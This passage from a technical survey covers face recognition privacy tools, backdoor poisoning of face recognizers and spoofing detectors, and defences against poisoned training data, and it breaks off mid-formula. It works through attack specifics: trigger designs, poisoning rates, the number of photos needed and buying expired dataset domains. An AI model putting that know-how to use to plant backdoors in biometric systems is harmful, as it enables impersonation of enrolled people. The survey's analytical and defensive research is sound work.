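
Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest building secret random choices into each user's cloaking program, so that a recognizer trained to resist one person's cloak might not resist another's. They note that existing programs don't do this and call designing one that does an open problem. The random choices would have to change how the cloak affects the recognizer, because cloaks that only look different could still share a weakness. Such a program would protect stored photos against a trainer who uses it, but not against one who waits for a better network.

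Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Segue, do give each user a secret key in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*. The key addresses a different problem, restoration, in which someone trains a network to turn altered photos back into clean ones. In their first experiments, several image-translation methods weakened the masks made by Chameleon, the FaceCloak team's tool.

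Their own system, ARFP, generates the altered photo z from the original x, the key k and a random number m. While training the generator, they also train a restorer A, which tries to recover the original from z without the key, and an authorised recovery network R, which has it. The generator and R minimise

λ₁·‖x − R(z, k, m)‖₁ + λ₂·L_id + λ₃·‖D(z) − m‖² − λ₄·L_rev(x, A(z))

The first term rewards accurate recovery with the key. L_id falls as the altered photo's embedding moves away from the original's. In the third term, a decoder D reads the random number back from the photo, and a wrong number suggests someone has changed the file. L_rev is the restorer's error, so the minus sign rewards photos that are hard to restore. The software alternates between improving the restorer and improving the generator.

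On eight recognizers that the generator had not used, ARFP protected an average of 95.9% of photos of ten people, and an average of 88.0% on the hardest recognizer. Judging from the percentages, each person seems to have had only 10 to 16 photos, so a single photo can shift one person's result by 6 to 10 points. In these tests, fixed recognizers tried to match the altered photos as queries, so the results do not show what happens when altered photos fill a gallery or a training set.

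The key also does not yet solve the problem of per-user randomness. If ARFP were a public program, a trainer could run it with many invented keys and fine-tune a recognizer on the results. High protection against fixed recognizers does not show that Ruth's key would still help against a recognizer trained this way. The restorer used in training also dates from 2026, and someone who keeps her altered photos can try a better one later.

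### Diversity against a growing gallery

Fawkes and LowKey alter stored photos so that searches with unaltered photos fail. Fan and colleagues call this gallery-target protection, and use the term query-target for methods that alter the photos being looked up. Their own query-target system, DivTrackee, hides Ruth's new posts from someone who already has a photo of her and wants to find more.

Their tracker adds every photo it recognises to the gallery. Many older methods use the same auxiliary photo of another person to guide every disguise, so the disguised photos resemble one another. Once the tracker has recognised one, the others are close to a photo already in the gallery.

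DivTrackee is designed to prevent this with a text-guided generator. It picks the auxiliary photo at random from a pool, keeps a queue of the person's earlier disguised photos, and penalises new ones that resemble them. Fan and colleagues report that its protection success against the growing gallery is more than 40% higher than that of older methods.

A similar idea might help with stored photos, but it faces a different problem there, because a single network unaffected by the noise defeats all of a person's cloaks at once, however varied they are. For example, mixing Fawkes 0.3 and 1.0 gave almost no protection against a network that one of the two versions could not mislead.

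### Fawkes and LowKey in 2026

In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) compared the two programs with their own image filters. They reasoned that people who dislike subtle blemishes may accept an obvious change that looks good. A generator imitates an Instagram filter while moving the photo's embedding away from the original's. Some filters used only ArcFace as a surrogate, and others used both ArcFace and VGGFace.

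Their strictest test compared each of 6,530 photos with altered copies of itself. The table gives the percentage of pairs that a recognizer still accepted as the same person, so lower numbers mean stronger protection. Moon is a black-and-white filter.

| Alteration | ArcFace | VGGFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4 | 99.7 | 51.9 |
| LowKey | 97.4 | 97.0 | 47.0 |
| Moon, one surrogate | 0.8 | 99.6 | 87.4 |
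| Moon, two surrogates | 1.1 | 7.7 | 9.6 |

None of the filters used FaceNet as a surrogate. FaceNet still recognised between 17% and 34% of pairs under the other filters in the comparison that used two surrogates, so Moon is the best case. Filters that used only ArcFace as a surrogate had hardly any effect on the other two recognizers.

LowKey's 97.4% on ArcFace is surprising, because ArcFace-trained networks are among its surrogates and its objective is to separate a photo from its own copy. The extraction pipeline may explain this. In this test, Lagogiannis and colleagues resized the photos and cropped their centres without aligning the faces, whereas LowKey computes its noise for aligned crops. TIP-IM also includes alignment in its optimisation, and it too was much weaker on whole photos. A second test, on 1,100 pairs of different photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild, each showing the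 same person, fits this explanation. The researchers cropped each face to the detector's box, and LowKey was about as effective as the two-surrogate filters. Both did better than Fawkes. The two tests also differ in their photos and in how the researchers formed the pairs, so the cause remains uncertain.

All of these measurements used fixed recognizers. No trainer fine-tuned a network on the filtered photos, as trainers did to defeat Fawkes and LowKey in the earlier experiments. The altered photo can be either the stored one or the query, since the similarity score is the same both ways. Protection fell when both photos in a pair carried the same filter. More of it remained when the filters differed, which supports Fan and colleagues' case for diversity.

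In a survey, 630 people rated how acceptable the altered photos were. LowKey's photos were the most similar to the originals by standard image measures but were rated among the least acceptable. Moon changed the photos most but was rated the most acceptable alteration. The survey used only the one-surrogate versions, so participants did not rate the filters that gave the best protection.

### Legal limits on scraping

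Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation more than better cloaks. ICLR Blogposts agree that legislation is more promising in the long run, but consider it slow and uneven between countries, and would welcome a technical stopgap.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling, deploying or using AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. As worded, the ban does not cover someone who gathers photos of one chosen person, as the tracker does in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

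## Backdoors planted through face training data

Cloaks and unlearnable noise help the person in a photo avoid recognition. A backdoor, once triggered, usually helps someone pass as another person.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a name

Suppose a poisoner adds the same unusual pair of glasses to photos of 500 different people in a training set of 50,000 images, and labels all 500 photos as Omar. The faces in these photos do not predict the label, because none of them is Omar's, but the network can lower its loss by learning to output "Omar" whenever the glasses appear. This shortcut does not increase the loss on clean photos, because nobody in them wears that pair. Unlike a network trained on unlearnable examples, this one learns the faces as well as the shortcut.

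The poisoning rate in this example is 500/50,000, or 1%. To measure the attack success rate, researchers add the glasses to new photos of other people and count how often the network labels them "Omar". If it does so for 960 of 1,000 photos, the rate is 96%.

A trigger can hide what is underneath or blend with it. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, describe both with one formula. Inside the trigger's area, each new pixel value is

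α·(trigger) + (1 − α)·(photo)

With α = 1, the trigger is opaque. With α = 0.3, a trigger pixel of 60 over a skin pixel of 180 blends to 144, so the face remains visible.

A poisoner who cannot change labels can add the trigger only to real photos of the person they want to impersonate. That person's face already predicts the label, so the network is less likely to learn the trigger. *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) compared several triggers on classifiers for 62 people from PubFig. A picture blended into relabelled photos succeeded every time, while a faint wave pattern in correctly labelled photos succeeded 11% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the wave attack cannot have reached the 10% poisoning rate stated for every attack. It could use only one person's photos, which were 1/62 of the total, or 1.6%.

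Accessories were among the earliest triggers for face recognition. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues used glasses. Their attacker changed labels but needed no knowledge of the network. Most triggers in the following years were digital patterns. For *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passananti and colleagues took 3,205 photographs to test whether real objects would work too.

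### From a fixed list of names to a gallery

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, note that earlier backdoor research focused on closed-set classifiers, while practical systems are usually open-set. A backdoor that makes a classifier label a photo "Omar" may have no effect in an open-set system, because the trainer discards the layer that produces the label. The embedding network remains and may still place all photos with the trigger close together, but the person whose name the poisoner used in training may not be in the operator's gallery.

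Suppose the trigger moves every face to about (0, −1, 0). This embedding scores −0.6 against Ruth's entry in the earlier gallery, −0.6 against Omar's and 0 against Lena's, so a system with a threshold of 0.6 finds no match. Now suppose an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, and the gallery stores (0, −0.96, 0.28) under the accomplice's name. Anyone else who wears the trigger then scores 0.96 against that entry and gets in as the accomplice.

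Researchers call this an all-to-one attack. Its success rate is the share of pairs of different people, both wearing the trigger, that the recognizer accepts as the same person.

Voth and colleagues planted such backdoors with a specially designed loss function, which requires control over the training procedure as well as the data. Le Roux and colleagues showed that altered data can be enough. They started with five types of network already trained with margin-based losses on clean photos from MS1MV2, and trained them further on a version of the dataset in which 5% of the photos contained a trigger and were labelled as the same person. The attack's success rate was at or near 100% on seven test sets. Accuracy on clean photos hardly changed, except in a few training runs that failed altogether.

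The version with correct labels was much weaker when the trigger was a small patch. On one network, GhostFaceNetV2, the attack succeeded on at most 7% of pairs. The stated poisoning rate for this version was 30%, which must mean 30% of the chosen person's own photos. That would be about 20 photos for an average person in MS1MV2, so the small number of poisoned photos may explain the weakness just as well as the correct labels do.

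### A face that matches everyone

*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes a backdoor that needs no accomplice. The trigger is the attacker's own face, which the system is meant to accept as a match for anyone in the gallery.

Guo and colleagues' recognizer compares two photos. A pretrained network converts each photo into 1,792 numbers, the software takes the difference between the two lists, and two further layers turn the differences into a probability that the photos show the same person. They kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only the two comparison layers, on pairs of photos from VGGFace2. In some pairs, they replaced one photo with the attacker's and labelled the pair as the same person.

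The poisoning rate is therefore a share of pairs, not photos. At a rate of 0.01, about 200,000 of the 20 million pairs were false, but all of them reused the same ten photos of the attacker. The dataset held 2.9 million photos.

The table shows how often, in percent, the attacker passed as an enrolled person. The tests used 5,749 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and 1,595 from YouTube Faces (YTF), a set of video frames. Three of the researchers played the attacker on LFW, and the YTF figures are for one of them. The ranges come from testing each attacker with three new photos.

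| Poisoning rate | LFW, one try | LFW, three tries | YTF, one try | YTF, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6–1.8 | 1.5–2.7 | 2.6–3.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 56.1–79.3 | 83.8–86.2 | 67.8–83.4 | 90.3 |
| 0.02 | 81.8–97.3 | 94.7–98.7 | 90.2–98.0 | 99.2 |
| 0.03 | 85.1–98.2 | 98.9–99.1 | 91.5–98.9 | 99.5 |

At a rate of 0.01, the success rate exceeded 90% only on YouTube Faces (YTF) with three tries. The lowest success rate, 56.1%, came from a photo taken from the side, while most of the ten training photos showed the attacker from the front.

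Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the whole training process, as a company that sells trained networks would. Someone who only adds photos to a dataset could not control how the trainer pairs them. The recognizer was also weak by current standards. Without a backdoor, it judged 94.5% of LFW pairs correctly, compared with 99.8% for ArcFace.

The attack depends on the two comparison layers, which can learn to classify any pair that includes the attacker as a match. A recognizer that compares embeddings by cosine similarity has no such layers, and geometry limits what a single embedding can match. Suppose an embedding of length one scores at least 0.6 against every entry in a gallery. It also scores at least 0.6 against the average of all the entries, so the average must have a length of at least 0.6. The squared length of the average equals the mean similarity over all pairs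 of entries, so that mean must be at least 0.36. Different people in a well-trained system usually score far lower. In the measurements by Deng and colleagues, even the nearest other person was 66° away, a similarity of 0.41, and most people are further away.

Le Roux and colleagues tried to plant a master key backdoor, which lets one face match any identity, in networks trained with margin-based losses. Their success rate never exceeded 15.2%, and the attack worked best on the networks that had learned ordinary face recognition least well.

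### Where the trigger ends up in the crop

Glasses work well as a backdoor trigger in face recognition because alignment places the eyes at fixed positions, so the glasses cover nearly the same pixels in every training image. If the wearer tilts their head, the glasses tilt with it, and alignment turns both upright. But a patch in the corner of a photo stays level when the head tilts by 20 degrees, so after alignment it is rotated by 20 degrees and in a different position relative to the face.

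The template also determines which triggers remain in the picture. An ArcFace crop of a typical adult face extends about 9 centimetres above the eyes and 10 centimetres to each side of the nose. Le Roux and colleagues used a tighter template that places the eyes 40% of the crop's width apart, so their crop extends only about 5 centimetres above the eyes and 8 to each side of the nose. A sticker 7 centimetres above the eyes would therefore appear in the first crop but not the second, and a badge on a lapel would be missing from both.

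Even when a trigger stays in the crop, resizing changes its size and removes some of its detail, as it does with protective noise. *Trembling triggers* notes that face recognition studies had tested backdoors using exactly the same trigger in training and in use, although the practical danger depends on how the network responds to inexact copies.

Make-up is tied to the face even more closely than glasses, and it attracts less attention than a patch. Sun and colleagues trained a generator that copies the make-up style of a reference photo onto the lips, skin and eye area of another face. They aligned and cropped all faces to 224×224 pixels and relabelled the photos with added make-up as one chosen person. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack's average success rate across three types of network was 96.0% for the 62 people from PubFig and 99.8% for 270 people from VGGFace2. The poisoned networks'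 average accuracy on clean photos stayed within half a percentage point of that of clean networks.

Training alternates between the generator and the target network. At intervals, the software adjusts the generator so that the network's features for photos with added make-up move closer to those of the chosen person, then replaces the poisoned photos. Sun and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker only queries the network and alters data. But replacing photos in someone else's dataset during training requires unusual access. The replacement mattered little, since make-up from a generator that they never adjusted still succeeded on 95.4% and 99.7% of photos.

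They also varied the make-up style between training photos, choosing the most suitable of several reference photos for each face, so that the poisoned photos would not form an obvious cluster. At test time they used only the most common style. The same generator drew the make-up in the test photos, so these results do not show that real make-up would activate the backdoor. Both tests were also closed-set, with far fewer people than a real training set.

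Results can depend on the amount of data. Warping, another trigger in the comparison, bends the image slightly. It succeeded on 99.9% of the photos in the VGGFace2 set, which had 500 photos per person, but only 24% of those in the PubFig set, which had 72 per person.

### A backdoor in the liveness check

Many systems run a spoofing detector before they compute an embedding, to tell a live face from a printed photo or a face on a screen. A backdoor in the detector can let an attacker use a picture of someone else, although it does not change whom the recognizer identifies.

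Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, chose one spoofed face as the trigger and hid its features in photos of live faces without visibly changing the photos. The altered photos kept their correct label, "live". A detector trained on them should learn to associate the hidden features with live faces and therefore accept the spoofed face as live.

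The attack worked for some detectors and test conditions. On SiW, a set of videos of 165 people, it reached 100% success against two detectors, with 50% of the photos replaced for one and 60% for the other, presumably counting only live photos. On OULU-NPU, which has 55 people, the best success rate was 43%, with 80% replaced. An attacker who can replace more than half of the live photos already controls most of what the detector learns about live faces.

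Iwamatsu and colleagues report that the damage to ordinary accuracy was small, but in one of the two successful tests the average error rate rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, which a trainer might well notice. In the other it fell slightly. They also made poisoned photos with TIP-IM, the tool that hides people from recognizers. Attacks using these photos succeeded 92% and 94% of the time in similar tests, but the photos had visible stripes.

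Changing the labels makes a backdoor much easier to plant. Le Roux and colleagues added triggers to spoofed faces and relabelled them as live, and a poisoning rate of 10% was enough for attack success rates of 99.9% to 100%.

### Whether a backdoor survives the whole system

Those figures describe a liveness check that receives the trigger directly. In a complete system, a detector must first find the face, and other software then crops it. Le Roux and colleagues therefore placed the triggers in the photos before detection and tested 20 combinations of detector, liveness check and embedding network. The next table shows the percentage of spoofed faces with the trigger that one backdoored liveness check, AENet, accepted as live.

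| Trigger | Liveness check alone | In the complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the corner of the face | 99.9 | 43.3 |
| Glasses over the eyes | 100 | 86.6 |
| Faint wave across the face | 100 | 97.7 |
| Pattern optimised for the network | 100 | 7.0 |

Glasses survived much better than the patch, as expected from the argument about layout, but they also cover more of the face. The optimised pattern almost stopped working, and Le Roux and colleagues suspect that alignment damaged it.

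To combine the stages, they multiply the share of faces that the detector finds, the share that pass the liveness check and the share of the remaining pairs that match. For a small patch and a poisoned embedding network, the result is

0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 ≈ 0.198

The backdoor worked 97.8% of the time, but the clean liveness check rejected about four out of five faces with the patch. The combined success rate may still be too high because it counts the liveness check only once, while the accomplice and the attacker both have to pass it. If each had a single try and the outcomes were independent, the attack would succeed about 4% of the time. The reduction would be much smaller if the accomplice could retry until the system accepted the photo.

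Poisoning may not explain all of the attack's success, because a clean network might also match two people who wear the same large, strange pattern. Le Roux and colleagues do not measure this directly, but their results for different combinations allow a rough comparison. The figures are the percentage of pairs of different people that the embedding network MobileFaceNet accepted as the same person.

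| Trigger on both faces | Clean network | Poisoned network |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 2.9 | 97.8 |
| Faint wave across the face | 89.6 | 95.3 |
| Patterned mask | 97.1 | 97.9 |

Poisoning was decisive for the patch but added little for the wave or the mask. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the clean network's patch was somewhat smaller and its figures for the patch and the wave come from spoofed faces, while the poisoned network's come from live ones. These differences are unlikely to explain the wide gap for the patch.

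Le Roux and colleagues poisoned a face detector so that the trigger made it report landmarks rotated by 30 degrees. The alignment software then rotated the face to fit its template, which produced a crooked crop. The embedding network was clean, but it had never trained on faces in that position, and it matched different people in about 82% of pairs when the trigger was a patch. With a wave pattern as the trigger, it did so in 98% of pairs, and the attack succeeded in the complete system 93.4% of the time. A network that relies on aligned faces can therefore fail when another component misaligns them, even if nobody altered the network's own training data.

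Results also varied with the setup in ways that are hard to explain. When the team added an image-quality check, the patch's overall success rose from 20% to 51%. An extra filter cannot let more faces through, so something else must have changed between the two tests.

In a small test with a real object, the team photographed ten people on two days, using a beige sticky note held near the face as the trigger. In the complete system, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time for photos from the same day but only about 20% for photos from different days, probably because the lighting had changed. Covering the edges of the note or drawing on it could also stop the backdoor from working.

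### How many photos a poisoner would need

Whether a backdoor is feasible depends on how many photos an attacker must poison, as well as on its success rate. Le Roux and colleagues gradually lowered the poisoning rate for the small patch on MobileFaceNet. At 0.05%, the backdoor still worked on at least 99.5% of pairs in every test set. At 0.01% it failed, with success rates between 0.4% and 4.2%.

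| Training set | Photos at a 1% rate | Photos at a 0.05% rate |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 4,944 | 247 |
| VGGFace2 | 33,000 | 1,650 |
| MS1MV2 | 58,000 | 2,900 |
| WebFace42M | 425,000 | 21,000 |

Only the MS1MV2 row is backed by an experiment at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. Le Roux and colleagues explain the sudden failure by suggesting that the network forgets the trigger between poisoned photos if too many training batches contain none. With batches of 1,024 photos, about 60% contain no poisoned photo at a rate of 0.05%, and about 90% contain none at 0.01%. The limit could be different for other batch sizes.

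Although these numbers are small compared with the whole dataset, they are large for one person, and the successful attack gives all the poisoned photos the same name. In MS1MV2, that person would have about 2,900 photos, compared with an average of 68, and counting the photos under each name would reveal this. A poisoner would also have to get the photos past the cleaning steps that compare each photo's embedding with the rest of its group.

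A company that trains networks for others faces none of these obstacles, and an operator who buys a finished network has no training photos to inspect. Guo and colleagues' assumption that the attacker has full control is therefore more realistic for a dishonest supplier than for an outsider.

### Datasets published as web addresses

An outsider can tamper with face data by buying expired domains in a dataset's list of addresses, which is the one route that researchers have measured. The table shows what Carlini and colleagues found for three face datasets in 2022 and 2023. The last two columns are lower limits.

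| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% (about 4,400) | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% (about 610) | 7 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% (about 190) | 15 |

The all-to-one attack is not made practical by the fact that all three shares in the fourth column are above 0.05%, because the buyer controls the pictures but not the names attached to them. Putting other people's faces at Omar's addresses has the same effect as relabeling those faces as Omar, but this works only at addresses that already carry his name. VGG Face has about 1,000 images for each of its 2,622 people, so even a buyer who owned all of Omar's addresses would control about 0.04% of the dataset. The 4,400 available images come to fewer than two per person if they are evenly spread.

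Le Roux and colleagues also trained backdoors using poisoned photos labeled with random names. On MobileFaceNet alone, the patch made different people match in 100% of pairs, but only 2.4% matched when the network was tested in the complete system. The poisoning rate was 5%, about 30 times the share of VGG Face that an attacker could buy for $1,000.

This attack also affects only people who download the pictures on a list after somebody has bought the domains. FaceScrub and PubFig include cryptographic hashes, short codes that change whenever a file changes, so a downloader could detect a replaced picture. Carlini and colleagues found that almost no download programs check them. VGG Face has no hashes.

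The researchers found no signs that anyone had already used the method. They checked only two collections of general images with captions, so this result doesn't show whether face datasets have been attacked this way. The large face sets in current use, such as MS1MV2, mostly circulate as image files, so expired domains do not affect those copies. Whoever hosts a copy could still alter it.

### Poisoning at enrolment

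*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* calls backdoors that require access to training data "far from feasible", because attackers often do not know which system they are attacking and have no control over the data used to train a pretrained network. Its own attack, FIBA, corrupts the gallery and does not change the network.

FIBA uses a patterned mask. The attacker computes the pattern on surrogate networks so that everyone who wears the mask gets a similar embedding. An accomplice enrols while wearing the mask, and other people who wear it can then pass as the accomplice. The steps are the same as in an all-to-one backdoor, but the attacker exploits a weakness that the clean network already has.

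In Le Roux and colleagues' test of a complete system, FIBA succeeded in 23.6% of cases, compared with 19.8% for the small-patch backdoor. FIBA's pattern had not been computed on any of the networks in that test. An attacker with an accomplice would therefore have gained only a less conspicuous trigger by poisoning 5% of MS1MV2, or about 290,000 photos, to plant the patch. The wave backdoor did much better, at 71.3%, mainly because the liveness check accepted 79% of faces with the wave and only 25% of those with FIBA's mask. A clerk taking the enrolment photo would probably object to such a large mask, so FIBA suits systems where people enrol without supervision.

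## Finding and removing poisoned face images

A model trainer can search for poisoned photos before training, or repair a network that has already learned from them. Compression and adversarial training can weaken protective noise, but they do not identify the altered photos. Because aligned faces are regular, a trainer can check whether a photo matches the others with the same name, and whether each area of the crop looks normal for that part of a face. The trainer can also look for an unusual pattern that recurs at the same place in photos of different people, as a backdoor trigger would.

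### Clustering photos by identity

Dataset builders already clean up wrong labels by comparing photos labeled with the same name, as was done for WebFace42M.

1. Use an older recognizer to compute an embedding for every photo filed under a name.
2. Link any two photos whose cosine similarity is above a threshold.
3. Keep the largest group of linked photos and discard the rest.

A profile can stay in the group without matching a frontal portrait, as long as a half-turned photo matches both.

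Suppose a poisoner adds a small patch to photos of 12 different people and labels them all as Omar. A clean older recognizer still gives them the embeddings of 12 different people, so they match neither Omar nor one another, and the trainer discards them. Poisoned photos are harder to remove when the trigger covers the whole face. Even a clean network tends to match photos that share the faint wave pattern from the backdoor tests. If these photos outnumbered Omar's genuine ones, the trainer would keep them and discard the genuine ones.

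Clustering is less useful against poisoned photos with correct labels, because they show the right person. It can even help someone who is trying to avoid recognition. If Fawkes has shifted the features of 19 of a person's 20 photos towards the same target person, the one clean photo is the outlier, and the trainer discards the photo that would have identified her. A detector trained on the output of Fawkes or LowKey avoids this problem, but only for programs the trainer knows about.

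### Spectral signatures

A network trained on the suspect data can be better than an older recognizer for identifying poisoned images, because it has learned to respond to the trigger. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) use such a network to find the poisoned images and then train a new network without them.

1. Train a network on the whole dataset.
2. For each class, take the features R(xᵢ) that a late layer computes for each of the n images, and subtract the class average R̄.
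3. Find v, the direction of length one along which these centred features vary most.
4. Give each image the score sᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄)·v)².
5. Remove the 1.5·p·n images with the highest scores, where p is the largest share of poisoned images the trainer expects in a class. Then train a new network from random weights.

The method works if the poisoned images lie far enough from the clean ones. Write μ_c and μ_p for the average features of the clean and poisoned images, and σ² for the largest variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups almost completely if p is below one half and

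‖μ_c − μ_p‖² ≥ 6σ²/p

If 10% of the images are poisoned, the averages for clean and poisoned images must be about 7.7σ apart. The proof also requires many images per class, roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by p, the fraction of images that are poisoned. For 512 features and p = 0.1, that ratio is 5,120, while MS1MV2 has an average of 68 photos per person. The method may still work with fewer images, but the guarantee no longer applies.

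Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and not on faces. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small coloured mark to one class. The method left at most 57 of the 250 in the dataset, and at most 7 of the 500. Networks trained on the remaining images responded to the mark hardly more often than a network trained on clean data. The method failed when applied to the raw pixels.

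Because the trainer does not know which class contains the poison, the method removes images from every class. In the test with 250 poisoned images, it removed about 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 were clean. The same setting would remove about five photos of each of the 85,000 people in MS1MV2.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) presents a backdoor that largely escapes this method. Its poisoned images have correct labels and look like ordinary members of the target class, but their features resemble those of images from another class with the trigger added. Among 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, the method found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes and about half of them for one pair, even though the test revealed which class contained the poison.

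### Activation clustering

Activation clustering uses the same kind of features but divides them into groups. In the version described in Guo and colleagues' survey of backdoors, the trainer reduces the number of features and applies K-means with K = 2 to each class. This produces two groups even in a clean class, so the trainer looks at their sizes. If the smaller group contains less than a chosen share of the images, at most 30%, the trainer treats it as poisoned, removes it and trains again.

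The method relies on a backdoored network recognising Omar's real photos by his face and the poisoned ones by the trigger, which gives the two groups different features. On handwritten digits, it reduced the attack success rate to 1.6% or less. It separates the groups poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10 images.

### A person with 20 photos

In this invented example, each photo has two numbers as its features. The first responds to a trigger and the second to the direction of the head. Omar has 18 genuine photos, half with the features (0, 1) and half with (0, −1). Two poisoned photos have the features (6, 1) and (6, −1).

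The average is (0.6, 0). The squared deviations from it add up to 64.8 for the first number and 20 for the second, so v points along the first. Each poisoned photo scores (6 − 0.6)² = 29.16 and each genuine one scores (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. A trainer who expects two poisoned photos removes 1.5 × 2 = 3 photos, in this case both poisoned ones and one genuine one.

With 12 poisoned photos and 8 genuine ones, the average moves to (3.6, 0), so the genuine photos are now further from it and score higher. The table also shows what happens with two poisoned photos if Omar turns his head further, so that the second number is 4 or −4.

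| Omar's 20 photos | Genuine score | Poisoned score | Three photos removed by spectral signatures | Groups in activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 poisoned | 0.36 | 29.16 | 2 poisoned, 1 genuine | 18 and 2; removes the 2 poisoned |
| 12 poisoned | 12.96 | 5.76 | 3 genuine | 12 and 8; removes nothing |
| 2 poisoned, large head turns | 16 | 16 | any 3 | 10 and 10; removes nothing |

In the second row, spectral signatures raise the poisoned share from 60% to 71%. Activation clustering separates poisoned from genuine photos perfectly, but the smaller group makes up 40% of the photos, which is over the limit. Removing that group anyway would delete every genuine photo. Both methods assume that poisoned photos are a minority of those under a given name, so they can fail even when poisoned photos are a tiny share of the whole dataset.

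In the last row, the direction of the head accounts for most of the variation, so neither method picks out the trigger.

### Why genuine photos raise alarms

Poisoned photos are hard to identify when a person has few photos, because there is no large majority to compare them with. Some people in WebFace42M have only three, so a single poisoned photo makes up a third of the total, which is already over activation clustering's limit. A childhood photo also looks just as much like an outlier as a poisoned one.

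When a person has many photos, differences in age and pose also spread them out. A person photographed mostly as an adult but sometimes as a teenager can form a large and a small group without any poisoning. A test by Tran and colleagues suggests that mixed classes are not always a problem. They merged cats and dogs into one class, and their method still removed nearly all the poisoned images. But that class had thousands of images, and the trigger produced a stronger signal than the difference between the animals.

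Natural-looking triggers are harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. If someone wears glasses in 4 of their 20 photos, those 4 could form a small group, just as they could if a poisoner had added the glasses. The trainer could check whether the same glasses appear on other people, but popular frames and make-up styles appear on many people too.

*Demon in the Variant* (2019) uses everybody's photos to estimate how features vary among photos of the same person. It assumes that light, pose and expression change features in the same way for every person, which Guo and colleagues consider reasonable for faces. The method separates the part of each feature list that identifies the person from the part that varies, then checks whether the photos under one name fit a single identity better than two. Pooling the photos lets a trainer learn how side views change features from thousands of people,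 even when one person has only a few side views. The assumption is less convincing for age, since some people's photos span decades and others' come from a single event.

### Detecting triggers with vision-language models

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, can look for an out-of-place patch without comparing the photo with others of the same person. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) used this ability in TrueBiometric, a defence they describe in *From Detection to Correction*. They showed each image to five commercial models (Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1) and asked for signs of stickers, unnatural make-up, inserted accessories or hidden noise. They classified each answer as "clean" or "poisoned" and treated an image as poisoned if at least three models flagged it.

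They used the hidden-trigger attack and MakeupAttack, the make-up backdoor described earlier. Two of the three test sets contained faces.

| Test set | Poisoned images | Missed by the vote | Clean images | Wrongly flagged by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 10 | 0 | 90 | 5 |
| LFW | 17 | 0 | 83 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 2 |

The paper's abstract claims 100% accuracy in detecting and correcting poisoned images, but the vote's overall accuracy was 95% to 99%. The samples are also small, so even with no misses among 27 poisoned faces, the true miss rate could be about 10%.

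Voting did not improve on the best single model, GPT-4.1, which classified every image correctly on both face sets and matched the vote on CIFAR-10. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 43 of the 90 clean PubFig photos as poisoned and missed all ten poisoned images in CIFAR-10.

It is also unclear how visible the hidden triggers were, because Wahida and colleagues describe the attack as using correct labels and imperceptible changes, but elsewhere describe visible patches and changed labels. A model that can detect a patch may not detect a perturbation of 8/255.

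The vote would raise many false alarms on a large dataset. It flagged 6 of 173 clean faces, or 3.5%. If 0.05% of the photos in MS1MV2 were poisoned, then at the same rates the vote would flag all 2,900 poisoned photos along with about 200,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged photo in 70 would be poisoned. A trainer with millions of photos might accept losing that many clean ones, but checking the flagged photos by hand would be a large task, and the vote would require 29 million queries in total across the five models.

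### Neutralising a trigger with noise

TrueBiometric keeps the flagged photos and tries to repair them. It changes their pixels step by step to lower the loss for the person's true name, until a classifier trained only on clean photos gives that name. To set a limit on these changes, the software first runs the repair with no effective limit on every flagged photo, takes the largest change it made to any pixel value, and adds 5%.

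Wahida and colleagues report that this repair corrected every poisoned image. But the largest pixel change in each photo averaged about 57 levels out of 255 on PubFig and 85 on LFW, far more than the usual limit of 8. Noise that strong can make a classifier give almost any answer, whether or not the trigger is still there. A better test would be to train a new recognizer on the repaired photos and measure how often the trigger still works, but the main results do not include this test.

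The repair also requires a clean classifier and the right name for each photo. A trainer who has both could instead correct the label or drop the photo. Wahida and colleagues propose using the same repair when someone tries to log in, but the system does not know that person's true name. If it used the name the person claims, the noise would push an impostor's photo towards the victim.

### Comparing images with verified examples

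A small number of confirmed poisoned images can make detection easier. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares every training image with a few that an expert has checked. On CIFAR-10, it used 22 checked images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

They first train a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to give images of the same class similar features. They then keep this network fixed. Write zᵢ for the features of an unchecked image and zⱼ for those of a checked one, and let gⱼ be 1 if the checked image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The estimated probability that image i is poisoned is

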